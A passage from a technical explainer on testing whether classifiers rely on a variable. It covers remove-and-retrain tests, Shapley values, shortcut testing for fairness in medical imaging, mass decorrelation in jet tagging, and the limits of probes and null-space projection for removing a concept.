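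Another remedy is to average each variable's credit over every possible order. The result is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. In the original example, *m* and *z* each get (0.096 + 0.300) / 2 = 0.198. If *z* is a copy of *m*, each gets 0.15. Averaging removes the effect of choosing an arbitrary order, but the values are the same whether the original classifier used *m*, *z* or both.

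### Remove-and-retrain tests

These problems arise because the retrained network is a different classifier. It may have the same design and learn from the same examples, but it can use whatever information the removal left behind. Researchers who study image classifiers have argued about this for years, because retraining also solves a problem.

Some methods rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. One way to test a ranking is to blank out the top-ranked pixels and see how far accuracy falls, though a classifier that has never seen partly blank images may fail on them whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of clean images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they blanked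 out a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%.

Most of the fall to 0.5% therefore came from the unfamiliar images, not from lost information. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining every time, a procedure they called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the ranking, but they still consider it very likely, when accuracy drops, that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original network did not use the pixels or other pixels carry the same information.

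*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates redundancy with the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier might rely on "great", and a correct ranking would put that word first. Without that word, a retrained classifier can still recognise a positive review from "liked". Madsen and colleagues therefore remove words in stages, retraining the classifier and using it to compute a new ranking before they remove more. On a set of medical records with many redundancies, only this version of the test showed that one common ranking method was better than random.

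Repeating the ranking makes the experimenter more likely to find every place where the information occurs. But from the second stage on, the rankings come from retrained classifiers, so the experimenter learns even less from them about which of those places the original classifier used.

Even a large drop in performance after retraining may have little to do with the original classifier. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of blanking out parts of bird photographs, neither of which used any information about a classifier. One removed scattered random pixels, and the other removed a random rectangle of the same total area.

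| Share of image removed | Accuracy after retraining, random pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can largely make up for scattered missing pixels, but a missing rectangle may hide the whole bird. Song and colleagues then blurred the importance maps from several ranking methods, which made the removed pixels clump together. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, yet it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, so the blurred maps were better explanations by ROAR's standard.

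The lesson applies to planing too. If planing one variable lowers the AUC more than planing another, the reason may be that more of the other inputs are correlated with the first variable. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR to evaluate explanations of image classifiers, notes that ROAR measures a series of retrained models. The paper therefore treats the result mainly as a sign of which features are important in the data set.

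### True to the data or true to the model

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the test. Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation can be true to the model or true to the data, and that each is right for some uses. They support this with two experiments that each compare the two kinds of Shapley value used in the earlier body mass index example. The interventional version credits only features the model uses, while the observational version spreads credit among correlated features.

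In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on a lending company's records to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features with both versions, then set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs the interventional kind of explanation, because changing a feature that the model ignores can't change the decision.

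The second experiment used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes' activity plus noise, and trained a model on 1,000 genes, including those 40. They used Lasso, which tends to select only a few features from each correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes for further study has little interest in which of several related genes a model happened to select.

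A removal test with retraining measures information in the data rather than the original model's reliance on a variable. Its defenders can reply to the objection that retraining produces a different model by saying that scientists often want to learn about the data. Ewald and colleagues make this argument for feature importance in general, saying that analysts often care more about the process that generated the data than about a model's internal mechanism. They prove that, for the best possible models, a drop in performance after deleting a variable means that the variable carries information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. When performance is measured by cross-entropy, the absence of a drop means that the variable carries no such additional information.

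Some physicists describe their results in the same way. In *Reports of My Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated*, Moore, Nordström and colleagues (2018) compared a network that received images of jets from top quarks with one that received a small set of jet-shape measurements. With jet mass added to both, the networks had AUCs of 0.963 and 0.961 respectively in the lowest momentum range, and their outputs were highly correlated. Moore and colleagues present this as an answer to "What information can the machine be using?", which they call a slightly narrower question than what the machine is learning.

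This defence is sound for conclusions about the data, but not for claims about a particular classifier, such as one a bank or hospital already uses. A model can even rely on variables that carry no information about the outcome. In Ewald and colleagues' simulation, X1 and X2 had nothing to do with the outcome, but X2 was an almost exact copy of X1. The trained linear model included the term 0.36 X1 − 0.36 X2, which normally almost cancels. Scrambling either input stopped the cancellation and made the predictions worse. Deleting X1 and retraining should barely change performance, so a test with retraining would miss this reliance.

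*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions of Shapley values controversial.

With an extra assumption, the data can sometimes show whether a particular model relies on a variable. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proposes finding the lowest and highest reliance on the variable within the Rashomon set of nearly equally good models. If the lowest value is high, every model in the set must rely on the variable. If the data contain an exact copy of *m*, the range runs from no reliance to complete reliance, so it doesn't show whether a particular model relies on *m*.

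The paper applies this method to COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and whose inner workings are secret. It studies models that imitate COMPAS's scores and concludes that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors. The conclusion assumes that at least one of the good imitations relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

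### Controls for the comparison

The experimenter should test each classifier on both unweighted and planed data. The table gives the AUCs for the example in which *m* and *z* are independent within each class.

| Classifier | Unweighted test data | Planed test data |
|---|---|---|
| Original, uses *m* and *z* equally | 0.896 | 0.725 |
| Original, uses only *m* | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Original, uses only *z* | 0.80 | 0.80 |
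| Retrained after planing *m* | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On unweighted data, the difference in performance between the original and the retrained classifier measures how much worse classification of ordinary examples becomes without *m*. For the original that uses both variables, this difference is 0.096. On planed data, the same original does worse than the retrained classifier because *m* adds noise to its score. De Oliveira and colleagues found this pattern in their jet images.

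Comparing the original classifier's results on the two kinds of test data requires no retraining. In the table, this comparison distinguishes the classifier that uses only *m* (a drop of 0.30) from the one that uses only *z* (no drop). It cannot distinguish a variable from its copy, because planing would make both useless.

Retraining without a variable can clearly lower one performance metric but not another. In the example, the best classifiers with and without *m* compare as follows.

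| | With *m* and *z* | With *z* only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.896 | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.374 | 0.500 |
| Negatives accepted when accepting 80% of positives | 20% | 20% |
| Negatives accepted when accepting 64% of positives | 4% | 16% |

Removing *m* doesn't change accuracy because *m* never gives a reason to change a decision based on *z*. When *m* and *z* agree, both give the same answer, and when they disagree, the two classes are equally likely. But an experimenter who can tolerate missing 36% of the positives accepts four times as many negatives without *m*. The rise in cross-entropy, 0.126, is the information that *m* provides about the label once *z* is known.

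**Shuffled weights.** Planing weights reduce a sample's effective size, to 64% of the original in the example, and this alone can lower performance. To measure this effect, the experimenter can shuffle the planing weights among the examples of each class and train another network. The shuffled weights are equally uneven but unrelated to *m*. With enough data, this network's AUC on unweighted test data should still be 0.896, and any shortfall is due to the uneven weighting.

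The control may understate that effect because planing puts its largest weights on the rarest combinations, such as positives with low *m*, while shuffling spreads those weights over the whole class. When the removal method is a penalty, the experimenter can shuffle the values of *m* within each class before computing the penalty. As a comparable control, Hooker and colleagues remove the same number of pixels at random.

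A classifier that has lost all the relevant information may still score above 50% accuracy if one class is more common or if part of the input remains. Madsen and colleagues therefore also measured performance after masking every word that could be removed, as a baseline.

The random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so performance varies from seed to seed. Madsen and colleagues trained with five seeds for each result. On film reviews, one language model averaged 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 points. On an artificial question-answering task, the same model averaged 81%, with an interval from 61% to about 88%. A five-point drop after retraining would therefore be clear on the film reviews, but on the question-answering task the choice of seeds alone could explain it.

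With five runs of each classifier and a standard deviation of 0.005 between runs, the difference between the two average AUCs has a standard error of about 0.003. A drop of 0.01 would be roughly three standard errors. Retraining with new seeds doesn't measure the noise in the planing weights, so the experimenter should also resample the training data and recompute the weights for some of the runs.

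Averaging over seeds can be misleading when the question is about one classifier. If *z* is a copy of *m*, the network trained from one seed may rely mostly on *m*, while the network from another relies mostly on *z*. The average describes the training procedure but may not describe any network it produced.

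## Varying the strength of removal and watching behaviour

Comparing the original classifier with one retrained without the variable gives only two data points, and the two classifiers can differ for reasons unrelated to the variable. An alternative is to train many classifiers that encode the variable to different degrees, measured by how accurately a probe can recover it from their representations. If the variable causes some behaviour, that behaviour should change as the encoding gets stronger or weaker. The same dose–response reasoning applies in drug trials that compare several doses instead of only treatment and no treatment.

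The behaviour being watched can be fairness rather than overall performance. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) measured unfairness as differences in error rates between patients of different ages or races. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a classifier's use of it may be justified, and a loss of accuracy after removing age would not show whether that use was harmful. Brown and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance.

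### Shortcut testing

The test has five steps.

1. Train a network in which two output heads share one encoder. One head predicts the disease and the other predicts the attribute, such as age.
2. Multiply the gradient that the attribute head sends back to the encoder by a chosen number. A positive number makes the encoder represent the attribute more strongly, zero leaves the encoder to the disease task alone, and a negative number suppresses the attribute by gradient reversal.
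3. Freeze the encoder and measure how well a fresh linear probe predicts the attribute.
4. Measure how unfair the disease predictions are.
5. Repeat this for many scalings and random seeds, then calculate Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between encoding and unfairness. It is 1 if the two put the classifiers in the same order, and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

The main experiment used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and the disease label was effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Brown and colleagues trained 125 classifiers, using five seeds for each of 25 scalings between −0.1 and 0.1.

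They measured encoding by the probe's average error in years. The probe was off by 11.9 years with ordinary classifiers, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained directly to predict age. The ordinary classifiers had therefore encoded some information about age without being trained to.

Brown and colleagues measured unfairness by fitting a logistic regression of the classifier's yes/no output on age, once for patients with effusion and once for patients without it. The average size of the two slopes, which they call separation, is zero if error rates do not rise or fall with age. A slope of 0.01 means the odds of a "yes" change by about 10.5% per decade of age.

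They also made two altered training sets. For the biased set, they preferentially dropped younger patients with effusion and older patients without it, which strengthened the link between age and the label. For the balanced set, they dropped patients so that the average ages of those with and without effusion nearly matched. The AUC and separation in the table are for classifiers trained without an age head.

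| Training data | Mean age with effusion | Mean age without | AUC | Separation | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 | 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 55.8 | 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 |

A negative ρ indicates a shortcut here because a larger probe error means *less* encoding. If age encoding makes the classifier unfair, classifiers with larger probe errors should have lower separation. The correlation was statistically significant on the original data (p = 0.016) and far stronger on the biased data, but not significant on the balanced data (p = 0.22).

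How well a classifier encoded age would, on its own, have been a poor guide to whether it relied on age. Among classifiers that encoded age about equally well, with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data. Only the biased data had a strong link between age and effusion that a classifier could use.

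The results were less clear for two other labels, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and any abnormality. Both showed the expected trend on biased data and not on balanced data. But on the original data, atelectasis showed no trend, and the abnormality classifiers that encoded age more strongly tended to be fairer, the opposite of the expected trend. Brown and colleagues suggest that the abnormality classifiers may have used age too little.

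For race, they used CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, and trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The label was more common among Black patients (19.8%) than among White patients (11.5%). The correlation between race encoding and unfairness was 0.469 (p < 0.001). It is positive because they now measured encoding by the AUC of the race probe, which rises with encoding. Some of the classifiers were fairer than the original and performed just as well, so that level of performance did not require as much unfairness as the original had.

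The acne case shows that strong encoding and unfairness together are not enough to establish a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other skin conditions. The classifier encoded age strongly, and it was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Yet unfairness did not change significantly as the strength of age encoding varied (ρ = −0.177, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause. Acne might look different in older patients, for example, or the training data might contain too few of them.

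### When no trend appears

The acne result is weak evidence against a shortcut. By the usual formula, its p-value implies a sample of about 100 classifiers. The same correlation across all 125 classifiers would have given p = 0.048, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold. The approximate 95% interval for the acne correlation is −0.36 to 0.02, and the correlation of −0.224 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion is well within it.

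The balanced effusion data give firmer evidence. Their interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.29, so any trend in the direction that indicates a shortcut is likely to be small.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any association large enough to matter. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) treat a correlation as equivalent to zero only if its whole 95% interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. They also require that encoding explain almost none of the variation in the outcome. They used 10,500 patients as data points, so the intervals could be narrow. With classifiers as data points, an experimenter would need nearly 400 of them to meet the first condition, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero.

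Brown and colleagues also checked the test on simulated data. They added a small red or green square to images of handwritten digits and trained networks to classify whether the digit was below 5. When colour and label were only weakly related, the test indicated a shortcut in 3 of 50 cases, close to the 5% expected by chance. When they were strongly related, it indicated one in all 50. Switching the square's colour directly confirmed that the networks relied on colour only when it was strongly correlated with the label. These simulations cover the two extremes, so they provide less evidence about moderate shortcuts like the one in the original effusion data.

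### Promoting and suppressing a visual cue

An earlier method can observe, promote or suppress a variable by changing one number, λ. In *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019) attach a small second network, the stethoscope, to a layer of the main one. The stethoscope learns to predict the variable, and the main network minimises its own loss plus λ times the stethoscope's loss. At λ = 0, the stethoscope only observes and doesn't affect the main network's training. A positive λ promotes the variable and a negative λ suppresses it, which is the opposite of the sign convention for the decorrelation penalty.

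The main network predicted from pictures whether block towers would fall. A tower stands if, at every level, the centre of mass of all the blocks above is supported. A sometimes misleading cue is whether each block would stay put on the one below with nothing on top of it. This cue gives the right answer for "easy" towers and the wrong one for "hard" towers, for instance because the blocks above counterbalance one that sticks out.

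A network trained to predict falls only on easy towers was right about 66% of the hard ones. Suppressing the cue raised this to 88%, and accuracy on easy towers stayed high. The stethoscope had also trained on hard towers, labelled with the cue but not with whether they fell, so the extra pictures could in principle explain the improvement. But *promoting* the cue with the same extra pictures made the network worse on hard towers. An effect of extra data alone should not reverse with the sign of λ, which is a strong reason to vary λ in both directions.

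The benefit stopped growing at a λ of about −10, where performance on the main task began to fall and the network's predictions became more closely correlated with the cue again. Fuchs and colleagues explain that the encoder was now pushing the stethoscope's accuracy below 50%, which required information about the cue.

They also froze a network after adversarial training and let the stethoscope continue to learn. The stethoscope's accuracy on the cue recovered to the level it reaches on an ordinary network. The encoder had retained the cue but kept changing how it represented the cue, which apparently also made it harder for the main network's output layers to use.

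This is a problem for any test that plots behaviour against recoverable information. The suppressed network behaved very differently from the ordinary one, but a probe trained after freezing would have given both the same encoding score. The effect of suppression would appear in a plot against λ but might not appear in a plot against encoding, so both plots are worth making.

### Reading the trend

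An unlucky seed is less likely to explain a trend across many classifiers than a single difference. The trend can also show whether behaviour changes gradually or only at extreme settings, where the classifier has begun to fail. But it describes a family of trained classifiers, and the original, which has a scaling of zero in this invented example, may not behave like the rest.

| Gradient scaling | Probe error, years | Separation |
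|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 13 | 0.01 |
| −0.01 | 12 | 0.01 |
| 0 (original) | 11 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.05 |

Suppressing age does not change the original classifier's unfairness. The rank correlation is still −0.89, which looks like a clear shortcut, because the whole trend comes from classifiers that the experimenter pushed to encode age more strongly. To learn about the original, the experimenter should look separately at how unfairness changes as the scaling moves from zero to negative values. Even a clear change there would describe retrained classifiers, which may have replaced age with something else. Brown and colleagues say only that their test detects whether a shortcut is present in the training set-up, and that it does not measure how strong it is.

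The correlation also depends on which classifiers the analyst excludes. Brown and colleagues excluded effusion classifiers with an AUC below 0.8, a limit they describe as arbitrary, and lowered it to 0.7 for the other two X-ray labels because the ordinary classifiers did worse on them. Some limit is necessary because a classifier that gives every patient the same answer encodes nothing and has no differences in error rates, so including a few would produce a trend even without a shortcut. But a strict limit can remove the classifiers in which suppression worked best. Reporting ρ for several limits would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

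The result also depends on how unfairness is measured. Separation detects error rates that rise or fall steadily with age, so it could miss a classifier that does badly on both the youngest and the oldest patients. The strength of encoding also has to vary widely. In the acne experiment, the probe's error stayed close to its original value over a broad middle range of scalings, which made a trend harder to detect.

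A more basic problem is that scaling the gradient may change other features along with the variable. Suppose pacemakers are more common in older patients. An encoder trained to hide age may also hide pacemakers, so a change in the predictions could come from losing either one. Probing for pacemakers at each scaling would show whether that information changed too.

Brown and colleagues applied the same range of scalings on the balanced data set and found no significant trend, so side effects of scaling alone probably do not explain the strong trend on the biased data. This is only a partial control, because a side effect that appears only when age and label are correlated could still contribute.

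One such side effect is predictable because the age head does not receive the disease label. Strong gradient reversal therefore pushes the representation towards independence from age over all patients, not within each class, which can create unfairness if the disease is more common in one group. In the earlier example, where *m* agrees with the label 80% of the time, a perfect classifier does not need *m*. If it has to accept half of each group, it must reject three eighths of the positives with high *m* but can still accept all those with low *m*, a gap of 37.5 percentage points.

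Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found this effect in a tabular data set called Dutch. They increased the difference between two groups in how common the positive label was, then made the representation nearly independent of group. The gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. When they required independence within each class instead, the gap was 0.03 and the AUC 0.89.

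In a shortcut test, this effect could cancel or even reverse the trend from a real shortcut, which is another possible explanation for the reversed trend in the abnormality classifiers. But the effect does not always dominate. For the chest X-ray label edema (fluid in the lungs), Parikh and colleagues reduced the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 by removing sex over all patients, and to 0.02 by removing it within each class. Giving the attribute head the true label would be a sensible change to the test.

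### Later uses and tools

Researchers can also look for a trend among classifiers that differ for other reasons. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared chest X-ray classifiers trained with different settings, excluding those with an AUC below 0.7. Classifiers that encoded age, race or sex more strongly had larger fairness gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five comparisons the paper highlights. These correlations are stronger than most from shortcut testing, but they are weaker evidence of cause, because a training setting that changes encoding may also change fairness directly.

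Yang and colleagues also tested their classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the classifiers that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. A trend found at one hospital may therefore not hold at another.

Measuring several behaviours at once can help show that removal has a specific effect. Askari and Golnari erased linearly recoverable information about sex, race and age from chest X-ray representations. This reduced age-related gaps in underdiagnosis but did not change how easily an attacker could tell whether a patient's records had been in the training data. If the erasure had simply disrupted the classifiers, both behaviours would probably have changed.

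*Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development* (2025) varies the weight of an adversary in a model for heart ultrasound and compares the model's performance on four heart conditions across sex and race groups. It also uses how well sex and race can be predicted as a proxy for shortcut learning, but the effusion results show that this proxy can be misleading on its own.

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detectors in one open-source toolkit. Many of them look for information about an attribute in a model's representations, and the toolkit counts how many detectors flag the attribute. Three of them flagged every simulated data set that contained no such information. On CheXpert, 6 to 8 of 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on the model, but without those three the count was 3 to 5 of 10. Cajas and colleagues caution that finding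 an encoded attribute does not imply that a model relies on it. Agreement among detectors of encoding therefore doesn't show reliance either.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called OSCAR. It divides images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to three models: the one under test, one trained to predict the attribute, and one trained for the original task on balanced data. OSCAR reports a shortcut if the tested model's ranking resembles the attribute model's more than the balanced model's ranking can explain.

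Achara and colleagues checked this with a series of training sets that ranged from heavily biased to balanced. The task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and the attribute was gender. The most biased set of 10,000 pictures had only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond, and later sets had more of both. As the bias decreased, the classifier's accuracy improved on the group it classified least accurately, and the similarity that OSCAR measures fell from 0.96 to below zero. The AUC of a linear probe for gender barely changed, from 0.982 for the most biased set to 0.972 for the balanced one.

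OSCAR therefore tracked the shortcut much better than the probe did. But it depends on the method that assigns importance to regions, and it needs aligned images. Two models can also rely on the same region for different reasons, so a similar ranking of regions does not prove that the tested model uses gender.

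## When an independent output still depends on the variable

A classifier can rely completely on a variable and still produce a score independent of it. Suppose *m* and *z* are fair coins that come up 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. This rule, the exclusive-or, is the earlier coin-product example written with 0 and 1.

A perfect classifier outputs the label, which is 1 half the time whether *m* is 0 or 1. The output is therefore independent of *m*, and planing *m* changes nothing, as in the earlier version. But a classifier that has only *z* can do no better than guess.

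| Procedure | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Plane *m* and retrain | 100% |
| Penalise dependence between score and *m*, at any λ | 100% |
| Delete *m* and retrain | 50% |
| Scramble *m* without retraining | 50% |

An experimenter who used only planing or a penalty would wrongly conclude that *m* doesn't matter. A fresh probe might not reveal the mistake, because the encoder could compute the exclusive-or in its early layers and pass on only the result. No probe could then recover *m* from the representation.

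Independence over all examples is a coincidence here, because it requires *z* to be 0 and 1 equally often. If *z* were 1 in 60% of examples, the output would be 1 for 60% of the examples with *m* = 0 and 40% of those with *m* = 1. Independence within each class doesn't require such a coincidence, because every perfect classifier has it, even if the label is a copy of *m*.

### Cancelling the variable's influence

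A score can also be independent of *m* because the classifier uses *m*. Suppose *q* and *m* are independent fair coin flips, the label is *q*, and one of the inputs is *r* = *q* + *m*. A classifier that outputs *r* − *m* uses the column *m*, and its score equals *q*, which is independent of *m*. If it output *r* instead, it wouldn't use the column, but its score would depend on *m*. Checking whether the score is independent of *m* would therefore give the wrong answer about whether the classifier uses the column in both cases.

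The second classifier uses *m* to cancel the influence that *m* has through another input. Scrambling the *m* column would change the classifier's score in half of the examples.

Some mass-decorrelated taggers compensate by design. Kasieczka and Shih give the formula for the linear correction that Dolen and colleagues introduced:

y′ = y − M (x − O)

Here y is the original score, x is the mass (or a function of it), M is the slope of the score against x among background jets, and O is an offset. Suppose x is the mass, M is 0.002 per GeV and O is 80 GeV. Two jets with the same original score of 0.60 and masses of 80 and 180 GeV get corrected scores of 0.60 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the tagger accepts the first and rejects the second only because their masses differ.

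Another approach is to vary the threshold. *Anomaly detection from mass unspecific jet tagging* (2021) divides jets into bins of mass and momentum, then sets each bin's threshold so that a chosen share of background jets, such as 5%, passes. In *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted H→bb̄ decays*, a mass-dependent threshold was more robust and performed better than adversarial training or reweighting.

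Compensation works well for a general reason. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show that, among rules that accept the same share of negatives in each of two groups, the most accurate one sets a separate cutoff for each group on the probability that an example is positive. They say the analysis extends directly to more groups. If the groups are mass bins and the negatives are background jets, this is the W-tagging problem, and the best tagger that accepts the same share of background at every mass generally has to use the mass.

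A network could learn such a correction without anyone building it in. *A generic anti-QCD jet tagger* (2017) lists a tagger that learns to vary its selection with mass as one option for keeping background rejection steady. Shimmin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had the mass as an input, so it could have learned to do this too. This is no problem in a search for a bump in the mass spectrum, but it is a problem for a removal test, because the network meant to show how well a classifier does without mass may be using mass in a new way.

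### When the classifier has to infer the variable

A classifier that doesn't take *m* as an input can still estimate it from proxies and compensate for it. Lipton and colleagues studied methods that use a protected attribute, such as gender, during training but not as an input to the finished classifier. These methods aim to give both groups the same rate of positive decisions, which would make the decisions independent of the attribute over all examples.

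The first case was a simulated hiring data set of 2,000 people. Past hiring decisions had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. An ordinary classifier based its decisions on experience and hired men at a much higher rate.

A classifier trained to equalise the rates nearly did so, but only by using hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the ordinary classifier would have hired, and it hired several long-haired men with too little experience. Making the output nearly independent of gender had therefore made the classifier rely on a proxy for gender, which the ordinary classifier didn't do.

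The second case used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, collected over 11 years. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "reject". The other features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59.

The equalising method changed 43 test decisions from "admit" to "reject". Five of those applicants were women, and all five resembled male applicants in their other features. The method could raise women's admission rate from 71.4% of the men's to only 77.6%. Separate cutoffs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Weak proxies give a poor estimate of *m*, so they may cause part of any loss in performance.

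Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that this behaviour is optimal for predictions of a numerical outcome. They assume that the hidden attribute has two values and that the aim is to minimise squared error. Under mild conditions, the best prediction that is independent of the attribute is a function of two quantities. One is the expected outcome given the person's features. The other, up to a constant factor, is

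Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x) / p₁ − P(group 2 | x) / p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups in the population. Δ is an estimate of which group the person belongs to. It is positive when the features x make group 1 more likely than it is in the population as a whole, and negative when they make group 2 more likely.

Deep networks appear to do the same in practice. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained networks to recognise attributes such as "smiling" or "attractive" in photos of faces. They penalised the squared difference between two groups' average outputs, using 12 penalty strengths for each of 72 pairs of target and protected attributes. They then froze each network's last layer and trained a linear probe to recover the protected attribute from it.

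A stronger penalty made the protected attribute easier to recover in 71 of the 72 cases, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points, to 98%. The output depended less on gender, but the layer just before it separated men and women more cleanly.

This alone does not show that the networks used gender to adjust their decisions. To test whether they did, Lohaus and colleagues trained a network with two outputs, f for the target and g for gender, and combined them as f + a₁g + a₂. With suitable constants a₁ and a₂, this sum reproduced a penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random seed did.

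They then replaced each person's g with the median value for the other gender. This changed up to 30% of decisions in the imitation of the most strongly penalised network, while retraining with a new seed changed about 7%. Few decisions changed for "smiling", where the penalty had only slightly reduced the difference between the groups.

The intervention was on the imitation, so the evidence it gives about the penalised network is indirect. Still, a network that ignored gender would be hard to imitate with a formula that gives gender so much weight. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect the same result from adversarial methods that hide the attribute from the last layer, but they leave open whether earlier layers would still encode it.

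### Why a probe for one variable uses another

Methods that remove a variable from the representation have a different problem, because the probe they rely on to locate the variable may also use features that belong to the main task. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even under conditions that should favour the probe.

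They call the variable to be removed the concept. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. The representation is frozen, and it keeps the concept's features separate from the task's features.
2. The concept's features alone are enough for a linear probe to predict the concept with 100% accuracy.
3. Among the examples closest to that probe's decision boundary, the task's features also separate the two values of the concept.
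4. Training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest example.

The fourth assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because ordinary cross-entropy training approaches the maximum-margin solution if it runs long enough on linearly separable data.

The proof takes a probe that uses only the concept's features and tilts it slightly towards the task's features, keeping the overall size of its weights fixed. If the tilt is a small angle δ, the concept's contribution shrinks by a fraction of about δ²/2, while the task's contribution grows in proportion to δ. With δ = 0.1, these are about 0.5% and 10%. The closest examples therefore move further from the boundary. Other examples may move closer, but they start far enough away that the tilted probe still has a larger margin than the original. Training will therefore always give the task's features some weight.

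Four invented examples show the effect. The sign of the concept feature gives the concept, and the sign of the task feature gives the task label.

| Concept feature | Task feature | Distance from boundary, concept feature only | Distance from boundary, both features | Task score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
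| −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 2 |

The concept feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy, but the maximum-margin probe weights both features equally because this raises the margin from 1 to 1.41. The task label agrees with the concept in two of the four examples, so the two labels are uncorrelated. The probe still uses the other feature because the labels agree in the two examples closest to the boundary.

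### What null-space projection removes

The last column of the table shows the result of using this probe to remove the concept. Null-space projection trains a linear probe for the concept, then deletes from every representation the direction that the probe uses. The experimenter usually repeats this until a new linear probe cannot predict the concept.

Suppose the task classifier outputs the task feature and doesn't use the concept. After one projection, it outputs half the difference between the task feature and the concept feature, so it now depends on the concept. Two of the four scores are now 0, so those two predictions are random, and expected accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A second projection would delete the only remaining direction.

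Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the first projection either mixes concept and task features or, if the probe happens to use only task features, damages those features and leaves the concept untouched. Later projections can't undo the damage, and each one in a new direction shrinks the representation further, so enough of them can destroy it.

This is a serious problem for amnesic probing, in which a drop in accuracy after such projections counts as evidence that the classifier relied on the concept. In the four-example case, accuracy drops by 25 points even though the classifier had not used the concept.

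### How an adversary can miss the concept

Kumar and colleagues analyse adversarial removal by adding a trainable linear layer to the frozen representation. The main classifier and the adversary are also linear, and in the proof both end up using the same single number from this layer.

The desired encoder computes that number from task features alone. Kumar and colleagues show that an encoder that also uses some of the concept's features can have a larger margin on the main task. Both encoders classify every training example correctly, so their numbers have the same sign on each one. The adversary bases its prediction on that sign, so its accuracy is the same for both encoders.

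Swapping the two columns of features in the example shows this. The task feature then takes the values 1, 3, −1 and −3, and the desired encoder outputs these four values. The other encoder adds the features and divides by √2, which gives 1.41, 1.41, −1.41 and −1.41. An adversary that predicts the concept from the sign is right half the time with either encoder, but the margin on the main task is 1 for the desired encoder and 1.41 for the other.

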